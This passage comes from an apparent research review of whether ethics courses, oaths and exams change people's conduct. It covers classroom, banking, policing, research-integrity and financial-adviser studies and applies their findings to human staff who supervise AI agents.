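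The newer work therefore strengthens the case that ethics teaching can improve students' moral outcomes, and it suggests which methods work best. It does not overturn the older finding that courses improve knowledge more than judgement.

### Compulsory attendance

In Watts and colleagues' analysis, mandatory courses had half the average effect of voluntary ones. This is a concern because training for overseers would usually be compulsory. The difference might arise because people resent being made to attend, or because volunteers are already interested in the subject and so learn more. If the second explanation is right, making everyone attend would not harm the volunteers, but would add people who learn less.

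Katsarov and colleagues' results were less discouraging. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, they found that students on mandatory courses gained less knowledge, but that making a course mandatory had no effect on attitudes, sensitivity, judgement or behaviour. Mandatory courses did better than voluntary courses within the same institution in the simple averages for attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour combined, at 0.59 against 0.39. Resentment should show up in attitudes, so this is some evidence against it as the main explanation.

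Students also have less cause for offence at a compulsory course than employees ordered to take one, because the course may simply be part of a degree they chose. Neither analysis settles how employees would respond, but an employer should not expect a compulsory course to match results from volunteers.

### When courses left people with worse scores

Average results can hide courses that do harm. In *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research has* (2010), Antes, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary research ethics courses rather than a new programme. Between 2005 and 2007, they contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools, and 40 enrolled their courses. From those courses, 173 people completed a test that presented ethical problems and measured how ethical their decisions were, how they reasoned and how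 they proposed to deal with other people.

The courses did not make decisions more ethical overall. Decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, became less ethical. Participants got better at some parts of reasoning, including being aware of the situation and considering their own motives. But they became less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more inclined to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

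These would be serious losses for an overseer. The head of recruitment faces pressure from a vendor that wants a sale, much as a scientist bidding for a contract faces commercial pressure. The agent supervisor will sometimes receive a request that no rule covers. He then needs to be willing to ask someone, and better insight into his own motives would not make up for failing to ask.

Antes and colleagues suggested that courses might overemphasize avoiding ethical problems, make students overconfident about handling them, or lead students to dwell on how ethical they already are. The first explanation fits the increase in avoiding responsibility, and overconfidence fits the reluctance to seek help, but they did not test the explanations against each other.

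The sample also limits what the study can show. It averaged about four participants per course, and the people who completed the online test may not have been typical. All of them came from the enrolled courses, so the results can't show how scientists who took no course would have changed over the same period. Still, only one in five of the instructors enrolled their courses, and those with the least faith in their teaching were probably less likely to do so. This selection is therefore unlikely to have made the courses look worse than they were.

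McCormack and Garvan (2014) replied with *Team-Based Learning Instruction for Responsible Conduct of Research Positively Impacts Ethical Decision-Making*, a study of a different way of teaching. In team-based learning, students prepare on their own, answer questions first alone and then as a team, and spend most of the class applying what they learned to cases. The decisions of students in the study were somewhat more ethical, and the students used more helpful ways of reasoning. They did not show most of the harmful social responses that had followed ordinary courses.

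The two studies are compatible, because one examined 40 courses that universities already ran and the other examined one carefully designed curriculum. The curriculum's better result might come from its teamwork, which gives students practice in listening to others and asking for help, habits that declined in the earlier study. It might also come from enthusiastic teachers, since the 2009 meta-analysis by Antes, Murphy and colleagues found that courses tended to do better when their evaluators had also taught them. An employer who buys a standard online module should therefore expect results closer to those of the ordinary courses than to McCormack and Garvan's.

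### From a test score to a decision at work

Hardly any of these evaluations measured what people did in their jobs. Even results labelled "behaviour" can be misleading. Katsarov and colleagues report an average effect of 0.69 on behaviour, larger than the effect on judgement, but it comes from five effect sizes and 121 people. Their definition of behaviour includes planned behaviour, moral courage and people's belief in their own ability to act well, and one study in the category measured whether people filled in a questionnaire carelessly. In medicine, a few evaluators looked at patients' charts or watched students with actors playing patients, but most used quizzes and questionnaires.

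The agent supervisor in the earlier example stops 12 of the 50 harmful requests he receives. If a test-score gain of 0.48 standard deviations carried over in full to his judgement at work, the share he judges correctly would rise from 80 to about 91 per cent, and he would stop 13.6. A gain of 0.25 would take him to 12.9, or about one more harmful request stopped in every 1,000 requests of all kinds.

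Improved sensitivity would help more. Katsarov and colleagues report an average increase of 0.42, which would raise the share of problems he notices from 40 to about 57 per cent, and he would stop 17 harmful requests. But that assumes he sees the facts and misses their moral meaning. If he misses most problems because he never opens the attachment, a course could greatly improve his sensitivity score and barely change the number of harmful requests he stops.

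Test conditions also differ from those at work. A student knows that an ethics test is about ethics, has time to think and loses nothing by choosing the honest answer. At work, nobody tells the supervisor which of his forty requests an hour contains the moral problem, and refusing one makes his queue longer. Students may also give the answers they think their teachers want. Katsarov and colleagues found that studies that corrected for this tended to report larger effects, so the evidence on how much it matters is mixed.

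Most ethics tests also cannot show whether people have become better at telling acceptable cases from unacceptable ones or have only become stricter, because test writers usually choose cases in which something is wrong. A test for overseers would have to include harmless requests that look alarming, such as a request to transfer medical files to a hospital entitled to them, and deduct marks for refusing them.

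Researchers in the field are cautious about what these courses achieve. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* cites the research ethics specialist Michael Kalichman, who says we don't know whether such education works. It adds that evaluations are often impossible to compare because courses differ so much in their aims and methods. The common hope that training would reduce serious research misconduct is "not supported by the evidence", according to NCPRE, an American centre for professional and research ethics.

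## Randomised trials that measured choices or conduct

Better evidence comes from studies that gave ethics training to some people, withheld it from similar people and then looked at what both groups did. There are few such studies, and apart from a test of a code of ethics on software developers and some trials of AI literacy teaching, they have little to do with computing. The others involve students buying lunch, bank staff giving advice, traffic police, and scientists. Not all the studies assigned people strictly at random, and two relied on questionnaires or tests.

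### What random assignment adds

Suppose the insurer offers an ethics course to its 60 agent supervisors, and the 30 more careful ones sign up. They already stop eight in ten harmful requests, while the others stop six in ten. Even if the course teaches them nothing, they will stop two more in ten than their colleagues. If the insurer instead picks 30 supervisors at random, both groups should contain about the same mix of careful and careless people, and any gap after a useless course will be due to chance. Random selection also evens out qualities that nobody thought to measure.

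This protection disappears if researchers regroup people by what they chose to do afterwards. If half of the thirty chosen supervisors skip the course, those who attend will probably be the careful ones again. Researchers therefore compare everyone who was offered the training with everyone who was not, whether or not they attended. That comparison understates the benefit to those who did attend, and a simple correction scales it up:

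effect on those who attended = effect on everyone offered the training ÷ share who attended

If the thirty chosen supervisors improved by five percentage points on average and half of them attended, the effect on those who attended is ten points. This calculation assumes that the offer alone changed nobody and that nobody in the other group took the course.

Researchers often randomise whole offices or classes rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other. The number of offices or classes then matters more than the number of people. Twenty supervisors who share a manager may all improve because of that manager rather than the training, so they provide much less evidence than twenty supervisors from twenty offices.

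### What students bought for lunch

Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations that were directly relevant to his question. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion. In 2017 he and two fellow philosophers ran an experiment, which they later published under the same main title.

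Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and received a link to an optional video of factory farms. The other did the same with an article and a video on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would look at their receipts.

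Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because he had found in earlier research that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors.

Cokelet and Singer were right. The researchers looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. Before the class, 52 per cent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and still 52 per cent among the others. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the drop came from many students cutting back a little. The drop showed no sign of fading over the several weeks of data.

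The experiment has weaknesses. The university let the researchers sort students almost at random in only one of the two terms. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and all who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. The assistants seem to have affected students' views, because the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent under one assistant to 59 per cent under another. The main statistical models allowed for repeated purchases by the same student but not for students sharing an assistant, so the result is less certain than its p-values suggest. Many of the meatless purchases were also snacks and drinks, so some students may have bought crisps instead of a burger.

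A second measure detected no effect. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for a restaurant with a well-advertised vegan menu, and a third of the students used it. About 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat. Because so few students used the voucher, the data cannot rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts.

Students' opinions only weakly predicted what they bought. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was -0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in buying between students. For a stated plan to avoid such meat, the correlation was still only -0.22. So if an employer surveys staff after a course and finds that they now hold the right views, it has learned little about what they will do.

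The charity article may also have backfired. It condemned spending on luxuries, yet the charity group were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending (d = -0.25). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or simply realised how much they would have to give up.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the experiment with changes. This time 730 students discussed the article on meat, about half of them after watching the video in class, and only some of the assistants were vegetarians. Among students who had the lesson, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while it held steady among students who were not taking the classes. Students were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and the receipts covered only 113 of those who had the lesson.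 The choice of who saw the video was closer to random. The video made no detectable difference to students' opinions or willingness to pledge a day without factory-farmed meat, though the drop in purchases may have been larger among those who saw it.

The 2023 article also describes a separate experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of their classes heard a lesson of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of those students' purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that it gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

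These studies are good evidence that ethics teaching can change behaviour. But buying lunch is an unusually easy case. The student faces the same choice nearly every day, nobody else has to agree, and the menu shows which dishes contain meat, whereas the insurer's supervisor has to discover that there is a choice to make.

### Advice from Dutch bank staff

Erasmus University Rotterdam describes a trial among bank employees who had sales to make. Job Harms and his colleagues recruited around a hundred Dutch bank branches and assigned half of them to an ethics programme, in which employees discussed dilemmas during their weekly meetings. In one dilemma, a customer wants to buy insurance because he fears that his dog will damage his new sofa, but the employee knows that the policy does not cover damage by dogs. The researchers sent mystery shoppers, who posed as customers, to all the branches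 before and during the programme.

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) reports that Harms found a substantial amount of unethical advice but no effect of the training programme on it. For overseers of AI systems, this null result deserves more weight than most of the positive ones, because the staff were doing their ordinary jobs, the training resembled what an employer might provide, and outsiders recorded the conduct.

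The trial could still have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose that shoppers visited each branch once during the programme and 46 per cent of untrained advisers gave poor advice, the rate Weitzel and Kirchler later found for a similar request. A trial of a hundred branches would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to about 20 per cent, but would usually miss a fall to 35 per cent.

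Weitzel and Kirchler studied the banker's oath, which everyone working in the Dutch financial sector has had to take since 2015. Employees swear or promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against other interests. *Swearing to be a good banker*, by Loonen and Rutgers, points out that the government made the oath compulsory without an empirical study to support it. Because all advisers had taken the oath, Weitzel and Kirchler could not compare them with advisers who had not, so they tested whether reminding advisers of the oath changed their advice.

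Researchers sent 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 bank branches. Each auditor said that he or she wanted to buy a car for €8,000, was thinking of borrowing the money, and had €12,000 in savings with no plans for it. A Dutch budgeting institute's calculator recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could pay for the car outright, and a loan would mainly benefit the bank. The researchers randomly assigned 67 branches to each of three versions of the visit. In the first, the auditor only asked for advice. In the second, the auditor began by mentioning the banker's oath and asking what it was for. In the third, the auditor complained that his or her own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests.

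| What the auditor said first | Advice favoured the loan | Neutral advice | Advice favoured savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4% | 49% |
| Asked about the oath | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Asked about clients' interests | 36% | 12% | 52% |

Asking about the oath cut the share of advisers who favoured the loan from 31 in 67 to 20 in 67, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. The drop after the question about clients' interests was smaller and could easily be chance. Most of the shift was to neutral advice, and the share who steered the customer towards savings, which was the good advice, barely rose. The average strength of the advice did not change detectably either. An overseer who reacted in the same way would pass doubtful requests on with a non-committal note instead of approving them, which would help only if somebody read the note.

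Something other than the oath's moral force may explain the change. A customer who knows about the oath may seem better informed about money, or more likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals which explanation was most likely. About 25 per cent chose a sense of moral obligation and 22 per cent a reminder of the customer's interests, while 30 per cent chose fear of a complaint and 20 per cent the customer's apparent financial knowledge. Formal discipline is rare, with 21 rulings in 2019 among some 87,000 bank employees, but advisers who don't know this may still fear a complaint.

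Before the results came out, the researchers also asked 122 Dutch specialists in regulation and policy to predict them. The predictions implied that a question about the oath would reduce loan-pushing by 26 percentage points, but the actual reduction was 16. The specialists expected the question about clients' interests to work nearly as well. People who write rules for overseers may be similarly optimistic about the effect of ethical reminders.

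### Traffic police in Ghana

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious trial of workplace ethics training, which involved police officers in Ghana. About 60 per cent of Ghanaians think that most or all police officers are corrupt, and traffic officers are known for taking bribes from drivers. The researchers randomly chose 21 of the 32 police districts in the Accra region and invited officers from them to a two-day course.

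The course tried to revive the motives officers had started out with and to give them a shared identity as "Agents of Change". It did not teach rules. On the first day, officers recalled why they had joined the police, described an ideal officer and practised dealing with the public through role play. A week later they did team-building exercises, watched a documentary about reform in another police force and set personal goals. For six months afterwards the trainer sent roughly monthly reminders to their WhatsApp groups, and in December 2019 the police held a ceremony at which the trained officers received certificates and lapel pins.

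Twenty months after the course, the researchers telephoned 412 officers they had surveyed before it. At the end of the call, each officer tossed a coin four times in private and reported the number of tails, earning 10 cedis for each one, a little less than an hour's wage. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but honest officers as a group would report three or four tails about 31 per cent of the time. Officers in the untrained districts reported those numbers nearly twice as often. Trained officers came much closer to the honest rate and showed no excess of four tails. The coin game is very different from stopping cars, but Harris and colleagues cite studies in which cheating in such games predicted absenteeism among Indian health workers and fare-dodging in France.

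This result is weakened by uneven attendance. Only about half of the officers in the chosen districts took the course, depending on who was off duty, so comparing trained officers with the others is not a strictly randomised comparison. The randomised comparison, between all officers in the chosen districts and all officers in the rest, showed a smaller difference, and one test of the full spread of answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). The paper's estimates of the drop in high reports range from about 11 to 18 percentage points and are not fully consistent with each other, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

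In the survey, officers in the districts chosen for training had slightly better attitudes to citizens, by 0.16 standard deviations. Adjusting for attendance raises the estimate to 0.34 for those who took the course. Officers' values also seemed to improve, though less reliably. The survey showed no robust effect on whether officers reported colleagues' misconduct, or on how closely senior officers monitored and disciplined their juniors. These last two results are more relevant to people who supervise AI agents, because most of their job is watching others' work and speaking up about it.

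Harris and colleagues also obtained police records, but only 17 districts had records that separated trained areas from untrained ones. In the three months after the course, officers in the trained districts each filed about 0.26 more cases against drivers per month than would otherwise have been expected, a large increase given that officers in the untrained districts had been filing only 0.19. Convictions rose almost as much as cases sent to court, which suggests that the extra cases were mostly sound and that officers had not merely become stricter. The increase in cases then faded, and there was no significant effect over the whole period after the course.

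The researchers offer several explanations for the fading. Officers may need continual reminders, since activity picked up again in the months after the award ceremony. Drivers everywhere may have started to behave better, although Harris and colleagues think this less likely. Or honest officers may have met resistance from their superiors. Every lower-ranked officer in the untrained districts was promoted between the two surveys, but those in the trained districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to be. If the training caused that difference, the police penalised junior officers for acting with the integrity they had been taught.

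The effect of training also seems to depend on whether people know their colleagues have been trained. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment with Ukrainian law students in which integrity training reduced their willingness to pass on bribes in a game only if they learned that most of their peers had received it too.

### Scientists who wrote about their integrity

In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019) tested whether brief reflection on integrity would deter such practices among 201 researchers in the United States. These practices fall short of fraud but can still mislead, for example citing only the studies that support a conclusion. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two writing tasks lasting three to five minutes. One group described how they modelled integrity in their own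 work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The other explained why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong.

Bruton and colleagues expected that writing about their own integrity would make people less tolerant of questionable practices, because people who had just described themselves as honest would want to stay consistent. All participants then rated fifteen such practices on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had written about their integrity gave an average rating of 2.83 for their willingness to engage in the practices, compared with 2.63 in the other group (p = 0.134). The two groups found the practices about equally defensible, at 3.01 and 2.94 respectively.

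This is a null result, though it hints at harm. The confidence interval for the difference in willingness runs from 0.06 points better to 0.46 points worse, so the data almost rule out a useful advantage over the other task but are compatible with a fair amount of harm. Participants who wrote about themselves also rated excuses for the practices slightly higher, and the practices' risks and impact on others slightly lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they are not independent evidence because the same people answered all the questions.

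Bruton and colleagues suspect that the task invited rationalisation. Among participants who had mentioned concern for other people, such as patients, those who had written about their own integrity found the practices more defensible (3.08) than those who had written about fraud (2.66). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is more a lead for further research than a finding.

The study also had no group that wrote nothing about ethics. Thinking about why fraud is wrong may have made people stricter, in which case writing about their own integrity could have been harmless but less effective. The scientists only said what they would be willing to do, and the study didn't observe what they did. Still, an employer who wants overseers to write something before approving a system would do better to ask them who could be hurt and how they checked than to ask them to affirm their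 values.

### Research ethics committees in Botswana

Members of research ethics committees have the job most like a deployment approver's. They read applications, look for risks to people who take no part in the review, and decide whether the work can go ahead. *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial from 2010 whose 71 trainees included current and prospective committee members, university teachers and research staff.

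The trial compared two ways of teaching, so it cannot show what would have happened without training. All the trainees attended a two-day seminar, were assigned online modules on research ethics, and had a place on another two-day seminar three months later. The researchers randomly assigned 35 trainees to extra practice. Each week for six weeks, these trainees received a case by email, analysed it in writing and got individual comments from a teacher.

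Assigning trainees the extra weekly cases made no detectable difference to their scores on a 40-question knowledge test, though the average across all trainees rose from 28.0 to 30.3. The 19 who completed all six cases answered about three more questions correctly than everyone else, after allowing for their earlier scores. Barchi and colleagues present this as a benefit of the cases, but random assignment is meant to avoid this kind of comparison, because people who finish six written assignments on top of their jobs are probably more diligent to begin with. Only 41 of the 71 trainees took the second test, so the trial could also have missed a real benefit.

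In the second test, trainees read five cases and picked out the ethical problems from a list of 15 real ones and 14 false ones. Tests in research on ethics training rarely include false problems. On average, trainees found 9.3 of the real problems (62 per cent) and wrongly picked 4.1 of the false ones (29 per cent). Those averages give a score of about 0.85 on the index of discrimination used for the agent supervisor, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. Trainees who knew more about research ethics found more of the real problems but picked just as many false ones.

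The weekly cases had no detectable effect on either figure for the group as a whole. Participants who finished all the cases picked about one fewer false problem, but this result was only borderline statistically significant, and again it may be that more diligent people finished. Fewer false alarms would help someone who approves deployments.

### Length, realism and closeness to oversight

The table sets the main trials side by side.

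| Trial | Length of training | Was behaviour observed? | Closeness to an overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat ethics | One reading and a 50-minute class | Yes, through receipts | Low: a personal choice with the moral issue in plain view |
| Harms, as Erasmus University Rotterdam describes it | Discussions in weekly meetings | Yes, by mystery shoppers | Moderate: a decision at work under commercial pressure |
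| Weitzel and Kirchler, banker's oath | One question from a customer | Yes, by disguised auditors | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Harris and colleagues, police | Two days, then reminders and a ceremony | Partly: a coin game and district records, plus a survey | Moderate: officers enforce rules and supervise juniors |
| Bruton and colleagues, writing task | Three to five minutes | No, participants stated their willingness | Low to moderate: professional judgement on described practices |
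| Barchi and colleagues, committee members | Two seminars and online modules, with or without six weekly cases | No, trainees took a test | High in the job, low in the measure |

Longer training did not reliably have a larger effect. One question from a customer shifted bankers' advice, while a programme of regular discussions did not detectably change it. Timing may be part of the reason, since the question came minutes before the advice, and the Ghanaian officers' records improved most when the course or the ceremony was recent. But the scientists in the writing study answered their questions straight after the task and were no less willing to cut corners. They had written about their own character in general, whereas the students had discussed one specific thing to avoid and the advisers had heard about a duty to the person in front of them.

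This makes it worth the insurer testing a specific prompt at the moment of approval, such as an on-screen question about whose data an action would send outside the company. The banker's oath trial supports this only loosely, because each adviser heard the question once, from a live customer who might complain, while a supervisor who sees the same question forty times an hour may soon stop reading it.

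People's stated views also changed more, or for longer, than their conduct. In the first meat study, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat called factory-farmed meat unethical, against 29 per cent of the others. That gap was about twice as large as the drop in the first group's meat purchases. In Ghana, improved attitudes persisted after 20 months, long after the district records had returned to normal. An employer that judged a course by a questionnaire a year later could conclude that the training was still working when conduct had already slipped back.

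The people whose choices were observed also already knew the relevant facts. The students could see the meat on the menu, the advisers heard how much the customer had saved, and the officers knew how their coins had landed. Any effect of training must therefore have come from changing what they thought was right or how much they cared about it. The insurer's supervisor mostly fails earlier, by not opening the attachment. Only the trainees in Botswana had to pick out problems for themselves. They had a printed list to help them and no queue of requests waiting, but after months of instruction they still missed more than a third of the problems.

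## Professional records after ethics exams and compulsory courses

Trials of ethics training are small and usually short. Regulators of licensed professions keep records that cover far more people over many years and list offences people committed in their own jobs. But nobody assigned the training at random, so researchers have to find similar people who were required to study different amounts of ethics because of timing, such as whether they took an exam before or after it changed.

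### Teaching, screening and deterrence

Requiring an ethics credential might reduce misconduct in a profession through teaching, screening or deterrence. The teaching effect comes from what people learn while preparing for the credential. Screening keeps out people who would have behaved badly, either because they fail or because they never apply, and it works even if nobody learns anything. Deterrence works because people who could lose their credential, and their income with it, take more care to stay out of trouble.

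| Effect | What changes | A study that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | The same people behave better | Vary the content that people study for the same credential |
| Screening | Different people do the job | Compare the later conduct of high and low scorers who studied the same content |
| Deterrence | People have more to lose | Change the penalty and leave the content alone |

If an employer sends existing staff on a course that nobody fails, and the certificate cannot be withdrawn, any benefit can come only from the teaching. A profession's good record after it introduces a licence is therefore weak evidence for such a course, unless researchers can separate the effect of teaching from the effects of excluding people who fail and being able to withdraw licences.

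### The investment advisers' exam

The best evidence on teaching comes from American finance. People who sell securities there must pass further exams before they can sell investment advice, including the Series 66, designed by NASAA, an association of state securities regulators. Its rules questions cover topics such as record-keeping and when an adviser may take possession of a client's money. Its ethics questions cover the duty to put the investor's interests first. The rest of the exam is technical, and NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) includes financial ratios, net present value and types of risk.

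Until 2010, rules and ethics made up 80 per cent of the exam. Regulators then cut that share to 50 per cent and gave the difference to technical material. *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) cites a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates divided their time according to the weights, those who took the old exam spent about 23 to 30 more hours on rules and ethics than those who took the new one, a difference much longer than most courses that employers run.

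Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to study advisers' conduct. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers with similar qualifications and experience who worked for the same employer in the same location and year. For example, two advisers might work in the same bank branch in 2015, one having passed the exam in 2009 and the other in 2011. They have the same managers, sales targets and local market, so a difference in their conduct cannot arise because people who passed the older exam found jobs at more honest firms.

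Advisers who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

How much that is depends on how common misconduct was to begin with. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, reports that about 8 per cent of people in the industry have misconduct on their record, ranging from failing to explain a risk to forging a customer's signature. That figure covers whole careers. The yearly rate is much lower, roughly 0.6 per cent for advisers in general, going by figures in Egan, Matvos and Seru's slides, *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. The rate in Kowaleski and colleagues' sample may have been somewhat different. But if six in 1,000 advisers who took the new exam offended each year, 4.5 in 1,000 of those who took the old one would, and the old exam's extra ethics coverage would prevent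 about one case a year for every 670 advisers.

For an industry with hundreds of thousands of advisers, that is a worthwhile gain from rewriting an exam. But an employer would not notice it, because a firm with 60 advisers would have about one fewer case every eleven years. A trial would need to follow some 36,000 advisers in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The randomised trial among Dutch bank branches was far too small to detect such an effect, so its null result does not contradict this finding.

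### What else might explain the advisers' better records

Kowaleski and colleagues think the old exam did more than reduce accidental violations by teaching people more rules, because the pattern was similar for serious offences involving fraud, theft or deception. The exam did not directly address theft or forgery, and advisers don't need a course to know that forging a signature is forbidden.

This argument addresses ignorance of the rules, but not selection. If a more technical exam attracted or passed less scrupulous people, thefts would also be more common among those who took it, even if neither version taught anyone anything. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection into the qualification is not the whole explanation. Differences between groups of advisers partly support this. MIT Sloan's press release *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) describes the effect as strongest among the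 least experienced advisers. Advisers who had committed misconduct before the exam, or had worked in the industry for several years, responded little or not at all. This is roughly what one would expect if the exam shaped people who had not yet formed their habits.

The comparison also removes most of the deterrent effect, because everyone in it held the same credential and faced the same penalties, whichever version of the exam they had passed.

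Timing is harder to deal with. In any later year, advisers who passed before 2010 had held the qualification for longer than those who passed afterwards. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, so the earlier group may look cleaner simply because more of its offenders have left. Other firms rehire some of these advisers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The problem is smallest for people who passed shortly before or after the change.

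The records also contain only the misconduct that somebody discovered. *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame* (Honda, 2025) shows that detection generally comes late and that the delay varies widely between cases. A delay that affects all advisers equally would not distort a comparison within the same year. But an adviser who has studied the rules closely might be better at hiding a breach, and no study of official records can rule that out.

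The new exam replaced some ethics material with technical material, and the data show only the combined effect of the two changes. More technical knowledge might have led some advisers to sell complicated products that later produced complaints. The reduction in ethics material seems the more likely cause, given the thefts.

Anyone planning a course for overseers has to decide whether to make this exchange. Sutherland says that the study did not assess whether advisers with more technical training gave better recommendations. For the head of recruitment, that outcome matters most. Replacing her afternoon on error tables with a second morning on fairness could make her more scrupulous but also more likely to approve the faulty software.

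Even so, the study is good evidence that substantial ethics training early in a career can affect what people are willing to do. Like the trials with students and bank advisers, it provides much less evidence about whether training helps people notice a problem.

### Advisers who left firms in trouble

Kowaleski and colleagues also looked at how advisers responded to misconduct by others. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo, an American bank, had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets and generate fees. Many of its investment advisers left, and those who had passed the exam with more ethics were the most likely to leave. These advisers were also more likely to leave other firms during a wave of misconduct or after heavy penalties. A firm that lost them in one year was more likely to have a scandal in the next.

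These findings are harder to attribute to better concealment, since someone who only wants to avoid being caught has less reason to leave before a scandal breaks. They also suggest that employers of overseers might want to track resignations. If several trained agent supervisors resign from the insurer within a few months, its board should find out why.

Resignation does not stop a bad practice, however, and may make it easier to continue, because the bank loses the people most likely to object and their replacements may object less. The exam's content also made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. One well-trained overseer in a department that approves everything may therefore achieve little and resign after some months.

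### Scientists who admitted to more

A survey of American scientists points partly the other way. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have to do...*, analysed a 2002 national survey of researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The survey went to 4,160 early-career scientists, of whom 1,479 replied, and 3,600 mid-career scientists, of whom 1,768 replied. They reported their ethics training and mentoring, and whether they had engaged in eight categories of questionable behaviour.

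The early-career scientists with ethics training were more likely to admit to problems in how they handled data. In mid-career, scientists who had received both separate ethics courses and ethics teaching within other courses were less likely to report breaches of policy, misuse of funds or cutting corners. Anderson and colleagues allowed for gender, field and type of degree, and concluded that the results cast doubt on whether training is effective.

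Mentoring had mixed results too. Early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics or research with them, or had taken a personal interest in them, reported less questionable behaviour. Those whose mentors had advised them on money and professional survival reported more. An overseer also learns from colleagues which behaviour the organisation rewards. If an overseer's manager teaches him how to keep his queue short, he may remember that longer than anything he heard in a course.

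Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reports Anderson's own suggestion for why ethics training might go with more bad behaviour, which is that lessons might give some people pointers on how to manipulate data. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Universities may have sent people to courses because their work carried more risk, or because something had already gone wrong. Chance may also have contributed. Eight categories of behaviour and two groups of scientists give sixteen comparisons for each kind of training, and at the usual statistical standard about one comparison in twenty would look significant even if training had no effect.

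Trained people may also recognise more of what they do as wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 untrained scientists have dropped inconvenient data without a good reason, but only half of them realise that this was improper. Those ten will admit it in a survey. If training cuts the number who do it to 16 and raises the share who recognise it as improper to 80 per cent, about 13 will admit it. Reported misconduct will then have risen by nearly a third, even though actual misconduct has fallen by a fifth.

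Better recognition of improper conduct cannot easily explain all the results, because it should also have increased admissions among mid-career scientists, and theirs were lower. Experienced scientists may already have known what counted as improper, so training had less to teach them about this. The survey has no independent record of what anyone did, so it is equally weak evidence that the training did harm and that it worked.

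An insurer that counted incident reports would face the same problem. Its supervisors might report five improper transfers in the month before a course and twelve in the month after. The insurer could find out whether conduct had really worsened by having a reviewer check a random sample of approved requests from both months, without being told which supervisors took the course.

### Compulsory harassment training in companies

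Companies have much more experience with compulsory training against sexual harassment than with ethics training for overseers. By 1997, three-quarters of American companies had mandatory programmes that told all employees what the law forbids and how to complain, according to Dobbin and Kalev's 2020 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that training and complaints procedures could protect companies in court, which gave companies a reason to keep the programmes whether or not they reduced harassment.

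Early surveys of American federal workers found no fall in reported harassment as training spread. Hardly any workers had received training in 1980, but three-quarters had by 1987. In both surveys, 42 per cent of women said they had been harassed in the previous two years, and in 1994 the share was 44 per cent. If women had become better at recognising harassment, that could have hidden a real fall. This is less likely because the surveys asked about six specific forms of harassment, though a small fall might still have been hidden.

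Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, judged programmes by the share of women in management rather than by the number of complaints, because training can increase complaints by making people better at recognising harassment. They reasoned that harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should leave a company with more women managers. They followed 805 American employers between 1971 and 2002 and measured how each employer's share of women managers changed after it introduced a programme, controlling for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

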